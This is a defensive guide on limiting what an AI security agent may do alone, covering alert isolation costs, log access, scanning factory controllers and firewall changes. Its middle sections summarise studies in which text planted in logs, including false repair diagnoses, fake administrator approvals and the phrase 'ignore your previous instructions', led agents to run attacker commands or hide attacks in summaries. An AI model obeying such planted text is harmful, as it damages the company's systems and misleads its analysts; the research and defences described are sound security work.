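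The laptop at 02:10 is one such case. If the program has already sent the password out, isolating the laptop won't stop the attacker from using the password elsewhere, but disabling the account might. D should count only the damage that the proposed action could prevent. For this alert, much of the benefit of acting at once may come from disabling the account.

Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to a second group, which steals data or locks up systems for ransom. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident response business Mandiant, reports that the median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The main reason is that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the figure doesn't mean that damage follows within 22 seconds. Such hand-offs appeared in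 only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Other attackers move slowly. According to Kutscher, the median time that intruders went unnoticed rose from 11 to 14 days, and for espionage it was 122 days. If a spy has been on the network for four months, another 90 minutes will usually add little to D, unless the spy is about to take something valuable.

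All these companies sell security products or services, and most of them benefit if customers believe that people are too slow. That doesn't make the figures false, but it may affect which ones reach the headlines. For example, Palo Alto Networks' research team reported that attackers needed 72 minutes from entry to data theft, but that figure covers only the fastest cases it investigated. The company deploying the agent should use the average time to estimate D, and use the fastest cases to test what would happen if that estimate were wrong.

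### The dispute over machine-speed response

The argument for letting agents act alone is that attackers now use agents too. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers says human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour, while AI agents issue about 1,500 (Columbus, 2026, *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*). In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the defences blocked it and took five scrambled passwords from the server that controls sign-ins within another 17 minutes. In July 2026, a decoy system run by Amazon recorded an agent completing an entire attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds.

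CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time because its president says there is no gap left to measure. CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* concludes that defenders who respond at human speed will fall behind. Kutscher likewise urges organisations to move at the attacker's speed and to treat routine malware alerts as urgent.

On 21 September 2026, AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a non-profit run largely by volunteers. Columbus reports that the institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to begin responding and another nine hours to contain it. Some of the volunteers had to travel so they could work together in person. An agent with permission to disconnect the affected server might have saved most of those 28 hours.

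It would still have been too late to protect that server, because the attackers gained full control of it within seconds of exploiting its flaws. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) reports that the institute credited its divided network and its staff with limiting the damage. Dividing a network into sections with controlled connections lowers D for every later alert, whoever responds to it.

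Attacks by agents don't always need an instant response. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes an intrusion that took agents just under ten hours. The same work would have taken people weeks, but a defender who noticed the intrusion in the first few hours would still have had time to ask a person. Many agent attacks succeed through basic security gaps, according to PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond*, and closing those gaps doesn't risk cutting off the wrong machine.

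The main weakness in the argument for speed is that it concerns only D. A faster attacker makes waiting more expensive, but doesn't make an alert more likely to be real or a wrong isolation less expensive. If an alert about the central server is right 9% of the time, D would have to reach about $3.6 million before isolating the server at once cost less than waiting. For the laptop, D needs to be only about $2,500. Attackers' speed is therefore a good reason to let the agent isolate laptops, but not the server.

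The growth in attacks could raise p as well, but probably not to 88%. If real attacks tripled to 30 in 10,000 events, an alert would still be right only 23% of the time. False alarms may also increase, because employees' AI agents can behave in ways that look suspicious. CrowdStrike found that, among the leads its threat hunters follow up, those triggered by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people, and not all of this activity is an attack.

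In *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), the Australian government sees a role for AI in running many response playbooks at machine speed during an attack, with people overseeing high-impact decisions. It would allow autonomous actions only if they are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible".

The same guidance calls for a person's approval of "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating a laptop changes the state of the network, so a strict reader would require approval. But isolating a laptop can also be narrow, approved in advance and reversible, so another reader would let the agent do it alone. The cost rule supports letting the agent isolate one laptop without waiting for a person, but requiring a person's approval to isolate the server.

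The agent could also respond quickly by blocking the server's connection to one suspicious outside address instead of isolating the whole server. Suppose a mistake would then cost $5,000 instead of $400,000, and the other figures stayed the same. The threshold would fall to 8%, so a 9% alert would just justify acting at once. If the block prevented only half of the damage, the threshold would be 15%, and the agent should ask a person first. The company should look for narrow actions like this before it debates drastic ones.

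### When the costs are guesses

The $500 cost of a wrong isolation and the $20,000 cost of a delay are guesses. Lee and colleagues warned that trying to put exact figures on every cost usually produces misleading results, and recommended comparing relative sizes instead. A practical way to do this is to ask how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision.

Large errors in the guesses would not change the laptop decision. With alerts that are right 9% of the time, the agent should still act at once if the delay costs only $3,000, or if a wrong isolation costs $3,500. The server decision would also stay the same, because acting at once would make sense only if F were below about $5,500. If a plausible change in one guess reverses the answer, the company should keep the action in tier 3 until it has better information.

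Rare disasters are a more serious problem, because the rule uses averages. Suppose wrongly isolating the server usually costs $100,000, but one time in 100 it damages equipment and costs $30 million. The average is still about $400,000 and the threshold is still 88%, but a company that couldn't survive a $30 million loss shouldn't take that chance. It should find out which servers could cause such a loss if isolated, and take away the agent's permission to isolate them.

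Attacks can also be ruinous. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now target backups and account management systems so victims can't recover without paying. Lee and colleagues advised using the worst possible damage from an attack when deciding whether to respond. If the company follows that advice, it should also use the worst possible result of a wrong response, or the comparison will always be biased towards acting.

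Vallabhaneni and colleagues propose testing each containment action on a simulated copy of the network before using it, to catch mistakes such as isolating the only server that translates names into network addresses. This could prevent some of the worst errors if the copy is up to date, but they don't report any test of how many it catches.

### Provoked alarms and repeated errors

An attacker can change p, which the rule treats as fixed. An attacker who learns what makes the agent isolate a laptop can also trigger isolations on purpose, using the company's own defence to damage it. If someone added about 700 fake alerts to the 110 in the earlier example, the chance that a given alert was real would fall to 1.2%, the laptop's threshold. With more fake alerts than that, the agent should stop isolating laptops on those alerts alone.

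Sending every alert to a person doesn't solve this. Lee and colleagues noted that a flood of reports can force a response team to raise its thresholds and ignore real attacks. The flood would also lengthen the wait for approval, which raises D. The company needs to limit how many times the agent can act and to detect sudden jumps in the number of alerts.

Honest mistakes can repeat in the same way. Suppose a faulty update makes the endpoint software treat an ordinary program as malware on 200 laptops. The agent may see 200 separate alerts, each of which clears the 1.2% threshold, and isolate every machine. But the alerts share one cause, so they are either all real or all false.

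If costs rose in proportion to the number of machines, 200 wrong isolations would cost $100,000, waiting during a real attack would cost $4 million, and the threshold would still be 1.2%. In practice, the cost of mistakes is likely to rise faster than that. One person without a laptop can borrow another, but 200 laptops are more than an eighth of the company's total, and losing them might stop deliveries and production planning. If that cost $1 million, and reviewers caught 90% of such obvious mass errors, the threshold would be 18%, and alerts that are right 9% of the time would no longer justify acting at once.

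A quantity cap limits the agent to numbers for which the single-laptop calculation holds. With a cap of ten, for example, the agent would need approval to isolate an eleventh laptop. A faulty update would cost about $5,000 before somebody looked, and one review could settle the other 190 cases. In a real attack, those 190 laptops would stay connected during the wait, so setting the cap too low is also risky. The cap also has to apply to all copies of the agent combined, because 20 copies with a limit of ten each could still isolate all 200 laptops.

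## Set limits for reading, reporting and scanning

Searching a log changes nothing on the network, so the company provisionally lets its agent do it alone. Making the agent wait 90 minutes at night before reading sign-in records would slow every investigation and prevent no outages. But logs contain secrets, and attackers can write some of the text in them. Scans mostly just send queries to machines, but some factory equipment fails when a scanner contacts it.

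### What the agent can see

People sometimes type their password into the username box, and the sign-in log then stores it as a failed username. Web logs can contain session keys, which let anyone who has them take over another person's session. Sign-in records also show when and where each employee works, which many countries' laws treat as personal data.

Technical facts can be sensitive too. A network's layout, for example, would show an intruder which machines to attack next. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents that help run networks, treats looking up the layout as a "sensitive read" and grades it separately from log searches.

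The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. They give the example of a calendar assistant that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The invented company could let its agent search the last 30 days of office logs and retrieve up to 5,000 records per search, though finding where one account has signed in during the past hour takes far fewer records. Because the agent can repeat a search, the company also needs a daily limit, perhaps 100,000 records, and a person should approve anything beyond either limit.

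The agent has no access to employees' mailboxes and doesn't need it, because employees can forward suspicious messages to the security team. Reading every inbox would also let anyone with an email address send text to the agent. The six agencies describe a phishing email that causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware.

Whatever the agent reads goes to its language model, which often runs on another company's computers. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to consider how long the provider keeps their data and which country's laws apply when they use hosted models to find weaknesses. The same questions apply to logs. Software can remove recognisable passwords and keys before the text reaches the model, but it will miss some.

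The record of what the agent has read can become another copy of any secrets in that material. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, labels, digital fingerprints of the text and pointers to the original, because keeping everything in full is expensive. This would also avoid copying the company's passwords into the record.

### How text in a log can steer the agent

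A language model receives its instructions and the material it should examine as one stream of text. Training teaches it to tell the two apart, but nothing in the program enforces the difference. Prompt injection exploits this and can get an agent to act on a log entry that looks like an instruction or trustworthy advice.

Attackers can easily get text into logs because logs record what visitors send. If someone tries to sign in to the company's website with a whole sentence as the username, that sentence goes into the log. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that visitors also choose the names of the files they request and the text their browser sends to identify itself. Cloud providers record all of this verbatim, as they should. Decoy systems, which defenders set up to attract intruders, increase the exposure because an intruder who leaves text on one knows that a defender will probably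 read it.

Inside the office network, anyone who can name a laptop or open a support ticket can do the same. The attacker doesn't need to break into the logging system or alter any record.

### A false diagnosis in the logs

In the most detailed experiment on this, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, 2025) attacked agents that keep websites running. They did so through telemetry, meaning the logs, performance measurements and request records that a system produces about itself.

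Their attack program first explored a website's public pages. It then sent faulty requests with a false diagnosis in fields such as the username. One diagnosis was that the errors came from an outdated web server and that the fix was to install an update from a source the attacker would control. The website logged the requests as errors, and more than 100 errors in a minute triggered an alert that started the agent. The agent read the logs and found what looked like an explanation and a repair.

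The researchers tried this on three demonstration websites, with two agent designs, two language models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The agent chose the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials. The attacker had no password and no prior knowledge of the system.

In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version and added it to the false diagnosis. This made the attacker's story more convincing because it included a true detail that an outsider would not know. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary could easily approve the repair.

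When the researchers replaced the false diagnosis with ten cruder, standard injection phrases, every attempt failed, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in 54% of them. A company that tests its agent only with phrases like "ignore your previous instructions" could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent is safe.

Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on security operations centres as well, because agents there read the same kinds of records. They did not test this, but later studies came closer to doing so.

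### Later experiments

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on 32 cloud logs and error reports containing planted commands that looked like instructions for fixing a fault. Each model received each text five times. When the models had permission to fix problems, Meta's Llama 3.3 ran the planted command word for word in 86% of trials, GPT-4o in 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. One model's explanation for its decision was "The resolution is documented in the logs."

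Recognising an attack did not always prevent harm. Sonnet detected the planted text in 72% of trials, but in 19% it ran some other command that Shah's software classed as dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and ran the rest, which changed a live setting. Even with harmless logs, Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials. Some of those logs described repairs that somebody had already made.

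Microsoft's prompt injection filter caught one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log entry. Telling the models to report their findings and not fix anything worked much better. Seven of the eight then ran the planted command in less than 2% of trials, but Llama still did so in 30%.

An agent without any tools can still mislead the people who read its reports. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had a small model, GPT-4o-mini, examine artificial logs of attacks, such as attempts to break into a database. Some of the logs contained a fake note from a security administrator approving the activity. With no defences, the model labelled 68% of the attacks in those logs as benign.

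Summaries were easier to corrupt. Pandey and Bhujang added text that imitated the end of a log followed by a verdict of "benign", and 96% of the summaries then left out the attack, played it down or accepted the false verdict. None of the summaries explicitly labeled the attack benign, so software that checked only for wrong labels would have missed the problem.

Marking the log fields as untrusted data cut the false administrator attack's success rate from 68% to 15%, but also requiring the model to answer with one of a few fixed labels raised it back to 33%. A fixed format limits what an agent can write, but an attacker may still influence which answer it picks.

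These models are well behind the best now available, and newer ones may be harder to fool. Shah's results also vary between models, so the company can't assume its own model is as vulnerable as Llama or as resistant as Sonnet. But an attacker can easily try many times, so even a low success rate matters if the agent can do serious harm.

### Limits on everything else

Planted text can trigger any action the agent may take without approval, so the limits on tiers 1 and 2 determine how much harm an outsider could do with it. With a cap of ten isolations, for example, one piece of planted text could cut off at most ten laptops.

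The company should enforce these limits with a policy decision point, which is software outside the model that allows or refuses each action the agent requests. Shayoni and colleagues compared this with other defences. They gave three small models network tasks and made a total of 240 attacks by planting text in tickets, alerts, logs and chat messages. The tools were simulated, so no network was at risk.

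| Defence | Attacks that led to an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% |
| Markers around the untrusted text | 18.3% |
| A second check by the same model | 10.0% |
| A ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% |
| A check against the official approval record | 0% |

The total ban also stopped every legitimate change, while the check against the record allowed all of them. Before any configuration change, the check required a current approval that matched the tool, the device and the exact change. A statement in a ticket that a manager had approved the change did not count as approval.

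The zero is partly due to the experiment's design, because none of the false approvals appeared in the official record and the researchers assumed that attackers could not alter it. The record should still be separate from the text the agent reads, because without a defence, false approvals, false emergencies and similar claims of authority succeeded in 97.5% of cases, compared with 67.5% for blunt instructions.

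The same applies to a ticket saying that the password-stealing program on the laptop at 02:10 is part of a security test. The company should keep a register of tests that only administrators can edit, and have the policy decision point check it before the agent closes the alert. If the test isn't in the register, the agent should treat the ticket as an unverified claim and investigate it.

Another defence is to hide text supplied by outsiders from the agent. Pasquini and colleagues built software that finds the fields a visitor can fill in and replaces their contents with labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see when it repeats. None of their attacks succeeded against this defence, and the agents did their repair work about as well as before. The software could still miss a field that nobody found during setup.

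Hiding visitors' text from an agent will be harder in security work. An agent investigating a slow website rarely needs the exact text of a username, but in an attack on a database, what the visitor typed may be the main evidence. The company could hide such text from the agent that can isolate machines and show it to a second agent that can only read and report. The first agent should not treat the second agent's conclusion as proof, because text planted by an attacker may have influenced it.

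### Where reports may go

An agent's report can leak anything the agent has read. If the agent chooses the recipient, a planted instruction could make it email a list of unpatched servers to an attacker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that nobody can hijack an agent into sending email if it can't send any. An agent that can send messages only to fixed recipients is nearly as safe in this respect.

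The company should keep the list of recipients for the agent's reports in the reporting software, where the agent can't change it. Routine reports would go to the security operations centre. The IT operations team and the factory's control engineers could receive short notices in a set format, such as the start and end of a scan. A person should send anything meant for a customer, supplier or regulator.

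A report can leak data even if it goes only to fixed recipients. When a report contains an image from an outside website, opening the report makes the reader's computer contact that website, and the image's address can include stolen text. Reports should therefore be plain text, without outside images or clickable links. They should also refer to sensitive log entries by number, so that readers with permission can look them up and passwords in the entries aren't sent to every recipient.

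References to the original entries also help prevent false diagnoses. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the fields behind any conclusion that an event was benign. Someone who checks the reference for an administrator's supposed approval will find it in a field that the visitor filled in. The reporting software should label such fields, because a tired analyst may not know which ones outsiders can write to.

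### Four kinds of scan

"Scanning" covers activities with very different risks. The simplest is passive listening, in which a device receives a copy of traffic already crossing the network. It sends nothing to other machines, so it can't crash them, but it finds only machines that communicate while it is listening.

Each machine has thousands of numbered ports, which programs use to receive connections. A port scan sends messages to these ports to see which ones respond. It often begins with a ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address to see which machines reply. A vulnerability scanner may then send further requests to identify the programs and test for known flaws.

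In a scan with login credentials, the scanner signs in to each machine and reads its list of installed software and updates. This is usually more accurate than guessing what is installed from outside the machine. But the scanner's account may give access to hundreds of machines, so the agent should never hold the password. The company can store the password in the scanner, restrict the account to reading, and let the agent start only scans that an administrator has defined.

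The fourth activity is exploitation, which means attacking a weakness to prove that the attack works. Some security products offer it as another scan setting, even though it can do everything that a real attack can.

### How a scan can stop a factory

*Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes three accidents. In one, a ping sweep reached a network that controlled nine-foot robot arms. One arm, whose controller had been on standby, swung around 180 degrees. A person was in the room but was luckily out of the arm's reach.

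In the second incident, a team ran a ping sweep to list the machines in a chip factory. A system that controlled production froze, destroying $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. In the third, a gas company hired consultants to test its office network, and they strayed into a section connected to the pipeline controls. The test locked up the control system, and the company couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

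Ping sweeps alone caused the problems with the robot and at the chip factory, without an attack or a full port scan. A ping sweep is among the mildest forms of active scanning and would barely affect an office laptop.

Factory controllers are more fragile than office computers because they often stay in service much longer. Duggan explains that their processors are typically generations behind and easily overloaded, and that their networks may be too slow for the traffic a scan creates. Their network software may also contain bugs that never show up in normal use, because the controller receives the same few kinds of message every day. A scanner sends many unusual messages, and one of them may trigger a bug.

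Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023) explain in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* that factory systems usually have a fail-safe design, which puts a machine into a safe state when something unexpected happens. Losing network contact can trigger it, so a scan that crowded out normal traffic could stop a production line without crashing any device. They add that many of these systems run operating systems that vendors no longer support, so a fix may not exist.

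Duggan's cases are old, and he doesn't name the sites or say how many scans caused no trouble, so we can't calculate an accident rate from them. But some controllers still have this weakness. In its plan for finding intruders around certain Rockwell Automation controllers, the security consultancy 1898 & Co. prohibits active scanning of controllers in production because the affected models fail when they receive malformed messages.

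The cost rule leads to the same conclusion. A routine scan isn't a response to an attack, so delaying it by a day or a week usually adds little damage, while a mistake could injure somebody. Stopping the scan would not restart a frozen controller or restore the ruined wafers, so the answer that justified tier 1 for office laptops, "yes, by stopping the scan", doesn't apply to the factory.

The main objection is that weaknesses may go unnoticed in a factory that nobody scans. Duggan suggests other ways to get most or all of the same information. To find machines, engineers can read the tables in network switches and routers, listen passively or follow the cables. To find open ports, they can run a command on the machine itself or scan a duplicate. They can then look up the machine's software versions in a public list of known flaws. This takes longer, but the agent could do much of the lookup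 from an inventory without contacting a controller.

Stouffer and colleagues warn that recording and forwarding events may slow down factory devices, most of which have little memory or disk space. The agent should therefore read factory logs only from the central store, never directly from a controller.

### Limits for a scan

Every scan needs a list of permitted targets. Listing a range of addresses is risky because someone may later connect a factory device within that range. The company should build the list from its inventory of laptops and servers, and the scanner should skip any address where it finds something else.

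It also needs a list of exclusions that overrides the list of targets. A list isn't enough to protect the factory network. The gas company's consultants were supposed to test the office network, but nothing stopped them from reaching the pipeline controls. The invented company should set its firewalls to block the scanner from the factory network, and the agent must not have permission to change the firewall rules.

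The rate limit should cover both the whole network and each machine, since a modest total can still overwhelm one device. Suppose the scanner tries 1,000 ports on each of the company's 1,500 laptops. At 100 attempts a second in total, the scan takes a little over four hours, which fits into a working day. A further limit of ten attempts a second on any one laptop keeps the scanner from sending all 100 to the same machine.

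Early evening is a better time for this company to scan its servers than the usual choice of night, provided that the operations team is still on duty. Fewer people use the servers at night, but a server that crashed at 02:10 might stay down for 90 minutes before anyone responded. Scanning 1,000 ports on all 80 servers at 20 attempts a second would take 67 minutes, so a window from 17:00 to 19:00 leaves time to spare.

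The scanner should stop automatically if a target no longer answers its regular health check, if a server's response time doubles or if the scan window closes. The operations team also needs a way to stop every scan at once without asking the agent. After an automatic stop, a person should find out what happened before the agent may start again, because an agent that just retries could crash the same server twice.

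The operations team should know about each scan before it starts. Duggan says that during any test of an industrial system, its operators must be ready to deal with problems, and where manual control is possible, people who can run the equipment by hand must be present. For office systems, a notice with the targets, times and the scanner's address is enough. The notice also helps the security team tell the scan from an intruder exploring the network, which looks much the same. But the company shouldn't silence all alerts from the scanner's address, because an attacker who took over the scanner could then work unnoticed.

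### Why exploitation needs its own permission

Exploitation has an advantage over scanning because a successful attack proves that the flaw exists, which saves staff from investigating a false finding. Scanners often judge a program by its version number, and a manufacturer may have repaired the flaw without changing that number.

An exploit may crash the program, expose customer data or leave a way in for somebody else. It may also give the agent access that the company never meant it to have, such as administrator rights on a server, even though the company put granting those rights in tier 4. Permission to exploit weaknesses can therefore override the rest of the permission table. Exploiting systems that belong to somebody else may also be illegal.

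The company can usually decide what to repair without this proof. Digital Watch reports that more than 40,000 publicly known flaws received an identifying number in 2025, while a US government catalogue added about 400 that attackers had used. The company would benefit more from first repairing any of those 400 on its network than from proving hundreds of minor flaws. The UK agency also warns that finding more weaknesses can make security worse if nobody has the capacity to deal with them.

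When it is worth confirming that a flaw can be exploited, the agent can attack an isolated copy of the server that contains no real customer data. A person should approve each attempt after checking that the copy has no connection to the live network. If only a test on the live server can confirm the flaw, a human tester should run it with the operations team standing by.

### Tiers for the company

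| Action | Limits | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Search office logs | Last 30 days; 5,000 records a search and 100,000 a day | 1 |
| Search beyond those limits, or retrieve the full network layout | One stated investigation | 3 |
| Read employees' mailboxes | None; employees forward suspicious messages | 4 |
| Report to the security operations centre | Fixed recipients; plain text | 1 |
| Send notices to IT operations and factory engineers | Fixed recipients; set format | 2 |
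| Report to anyone else | A person checks the text and recipient | 3 |
| Scan office laptops | Listed laptops; working hours; 100 attempts a second | 1 |
| Scan servers the factory doesn't need | Listed servers; 17:00 to 19:00; 20 attempts a second | 2 |
| Scan servers the factory needs | Planned maintenance; factory engineers present | 3 |
| Analyse copied factory traffic and stored factory logs | No connection back to the factory network | 1 |
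| Scan the factory control network | None; engineers use other methods | 4 |
| Exploit a weakness on an isolated copy | One named weakness at a time | 3 |
| Exploit a weakness on a live system | None | 4 |

Tier 3, which requires a person to approve each scan, probably isn't enough protection for the factory control network. An analyst in the security operations centre probably can't tell which controllers would keep working during a scan, and the permission could be used by mistake or through a planted request. Engineers who need an active scan can run it themselves during a planned shutdown, with the robot arms powered off.

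## Set limits for changing firewall rules

The company's firewalls keep the scanner out of the factory network, so the agent must not be able to change the rules that do this. Other changes, such as blocking an address that is attacking the company's website, could be useful but are hard to grade because the effect of a rule depends on the rules around it. A rule that is harmless at the bottom of the list can cut off an application if it is placed at the top.

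### How a firewall applies its rules

A firewall compares each new connection with a list of rules. Each rule gives a source, a destination, usually a port, and whether to allow or block the connection. Most firewalls check the list from the top and apply only the first rule that matches. The last rule normally blocks any connection that no earlier rule has allowed, which engineers call default deny.

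Suppose one of the company's firewalls had just these five rules, with the ports left out.

| Order | From | To | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Administrators' machines and the agent | Firewall manager | Allow |
| 2 | Guest Wi-Fi | Order system | Block |
| 3 | Any address inside the company | Order system | Allow |
| 4 | One supplier's address | Order system | Allow |
| 5 | Anything | Anything | Block |

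When a sales laptop connects to the order system, rules 1 and 2 don't match, so rule 3 allows it. A visitor's phone on the guest Wi-Fi would also match rule 3, because guest addresses count as inside the company, but rule 2 comes first and blocks it.

Now suppose the agent sees attempts to log in to the order system with stolen passwords from an outside address, and adds a rule at the top that blocks the address. All of the supplier's computers share that address, and only one of them has a virus. Because the new rule comes before rule 4, none of the supplier's computers can use the order system anymore.

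Another day, an employee in a meeting room complains that the order system won't load. The employee's laptop has joined the guest Wi-Fi, so rule 2 is blocking it. The agent moves rule 3 above rule 2, and the order system loads, but now every visitor can reach it too.

Then somebody on an office laptop tries to guess the password for the firewall manager, and the agent adds a rule that blocks all connections to the manager. The new rule would be harmless below rule 1, but at the top it shuts out both the administrators and the agent, and somebody may have to walk to the firewall and plug in a cable. Adding a rule is normally a write, but this one counts as a delete because the agent can no longer connect to remove it.

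### Wrong blocks and wrong openings

The supplier will probably phone within an hour or two, but nobody will report the guest Wi-Fi mistake, because everything that worked before still works. Many organisations record blocked connections but not all allowed ones, so the firewall's log might not show that a visitor used the opening. The company might not find the mistake until its next review of the rules, or until after an attacker has found it.

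The harm from a firewall rule that wrongly allows traffic depends mostly on how long the rule lasts. If there is a one in 1,000 chance each day that somebody misuses the opening, the chance of misuse is 18% over 200 days but 0.1% over one day. Any rule that allows traffic should therefore have an end date, and a person should approve it first. An attacker who plants text in a log would also want the agent to make this kind of change more than any other.

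Attackers can also exploit blocks. In some kinds of traffic, the sender can fake the source address, so an attacker could make the supplier or the company's bank appear to be scanning the network. The company needs a list of addresses that the agent may never block, including suppliers, banks, software update services and the connections that staff use from home.

Blocking traffic between machines inside the network is riskier than blocking outside addresses because programs often depend on each other in ways that nobody has written down. For example, if the agent blocked a server from contacting the user directory, staff might be unable to sign in to a program that seems unrelated to either one.

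Some wrong blocks stay hidden too. If a block stops only the nightly backup or a quarterly payment, the complaint may come weeks later. A fire alarm that dials out over the network might not need its connection for years.

### What bad changes have cost

In September 2025, the Australian phone company Optus took about 13 hours to notice that it was wrongly blocking emergency calls. AAP's *Mistakes, gaps during deadly Optus triple zero outage* reports that the block began during a firewall upgrade and stopped 455 of 605 emergency calls from connecting. Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* for the government linked the outage to three deaths, though other counts differ. ACMA (2026), Australia's communications regulator, has since sued Optus over 1,005 alleged breaches of its emergency call obligations, each carrying a maximum penalty of A$250,000.

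According to TelSoc's account of the independent review that Optus commissioned, an engineer had doubts about the procedure and decided to isolate the firewall as a precaution. Staff then locked a call gateway without first diverting its traffic. Ordinary calls soon went through another route, but most emergency calls did not. Three reviewers at Nokia, the contractor doing the work, had not noticed that the diversion was missing. Nokia had also rated the change as "no impact", so it skipped a deeper engineering review.

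Alerts began within minutes, and Nokia's staff assumed the planned work had caused them. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the failure in a few states. Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage* (2025) reports that the first call failed at 12:18 am. Optus started testing emergency calls only after an ambulance service contacted it that afternoon.

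The review blamed staff for not following procedure. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) objects that the engineers did follow the procedure their colleagues had reviewed, and that the procedure was wrong. This criticism seems fair, and it matters for agents because human approval doesn't make a flawed plan safe. If staff had made a test emergency call from the affected area as soon as they locked the gateway, they would probably have found the problem.

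Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had two outages late in 2025. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the first to a change in database permissions that doubled the size of a file used to recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare sent the file to all its machines, where the software that routes traffic couldn't load it and failed. Core traffic took about three hours to recover, and the last services took nearly six.

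A new version of the file went out every five minutes, and at first some versions were good. The network kept recovering and failing again, so staff suspected an attack. An agent could also mistake an outage it had caused for an attack, and block more addresses in response. If a health check fails soon after the agent changes a rule, the company should undo that change before the agent may make another.

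On some of Cloudflare's machines, the software kept running but scored every visitor as a likely bot. Customers with rules to block bots then blocked real people, although nobody had edited those rules. Any firewall rule that relies on a score or list supplied by someone else carries the same risk.

The second outage, on 5 December, lasted about 25 minutes and affected 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) reports that staff were gradually introducing protection against a newly discovered flaw when they found that an internal testing tool didn't support it. They turned off the tool's rules through a different system, which updates every server within seconds. Staff had often disabled rules this way, but never a rule of that type, and doing so triggered a years-old bug in the software. Turning off a rule can therefore cause an outage, although it is usually safer than deleting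 the rule.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, several large American organisations had outages within a week. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked those at the National Security Agency and several banks to botched security patches. AI models had been finding flaws faster than staff could safely fix them. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, compared with 170 a year earlier. Officials ruled out a coordinated cyberattack, but the evidence for the link to patching comes from the spokesperson and from unnamed people who described private talks with Congress, so the link is less certain than the causes of the Cloudflare outages.

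The grounding of flights across the United States on 13 November had a different cause, the replacement of a router (a device that directs traffic between parts of a network). MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that a flood of connection attempts disrupted 17 of the country's 22 regional air traffic control centres. The disruption began at about 3:30 pm, and flights resumed at 8:15 pm. Operators cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the fault.

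The technician had continued despite problems configuring the router, unaware of a defect in the main fibre line, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. WPXI's *Routers' 'incompatibility' was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) reports that L3Harris had done similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. Optus's contractor had upgraded 15 firewalls without trouble before the failure at the sixteenth. A record of successful upgrades gives little protection when the next site or procedure differs from earlier ones.

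None of these accounts attributes a harmful change to an AI agent. The outages are evidence of the damage bad network changes can do, but not of how often agents make them.

### Where one current product stops

Amazon's DevOps Agent investigates faults in the company's cloud firewall service but leaves the repair to people. An alarm starts the agent, which reads the firewall's logs and rules, the network's routes and a record of recent changes. It then identifies the likely cause and presents a repair plan for review, according to Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents*.

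Amazon demonstrates this with three faults. In the first, a list of forbidden websites blocks a site that an application needs. In the second, rules are in the wrong order of priority, much like in the guest Wi-Fi example. In the third, traffic leaves through one firewall and the reply returns through another, which can block the reply because it has no record of the original connection.

Under the invented company's tiers, this agent may read (tier 1) but may not change rules (tier 4). That is a sensible place to start, since diagnosis takes much of the time spent on a firewall fault and a wrong diagnosis changes nothing by itself. The danger is then that the reviewer approves a bad plan. Forlini quotes a software executive, Amit Shah, as saying that someone approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". A repair plan for a firewall should therefore come with the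 results of the checks below.

### Check the change before making it

The company can simulate a change by replaying recorded traffic against a copy of the rules and listing every connection that the new rules would treat differently. For the block on the supplier's address, the list would include hundreds of the supplier's connections that the firewall had allowed in the past month. A month of records may not include a payment that runs once a quarter, so the company should keep longer records for its important systems.

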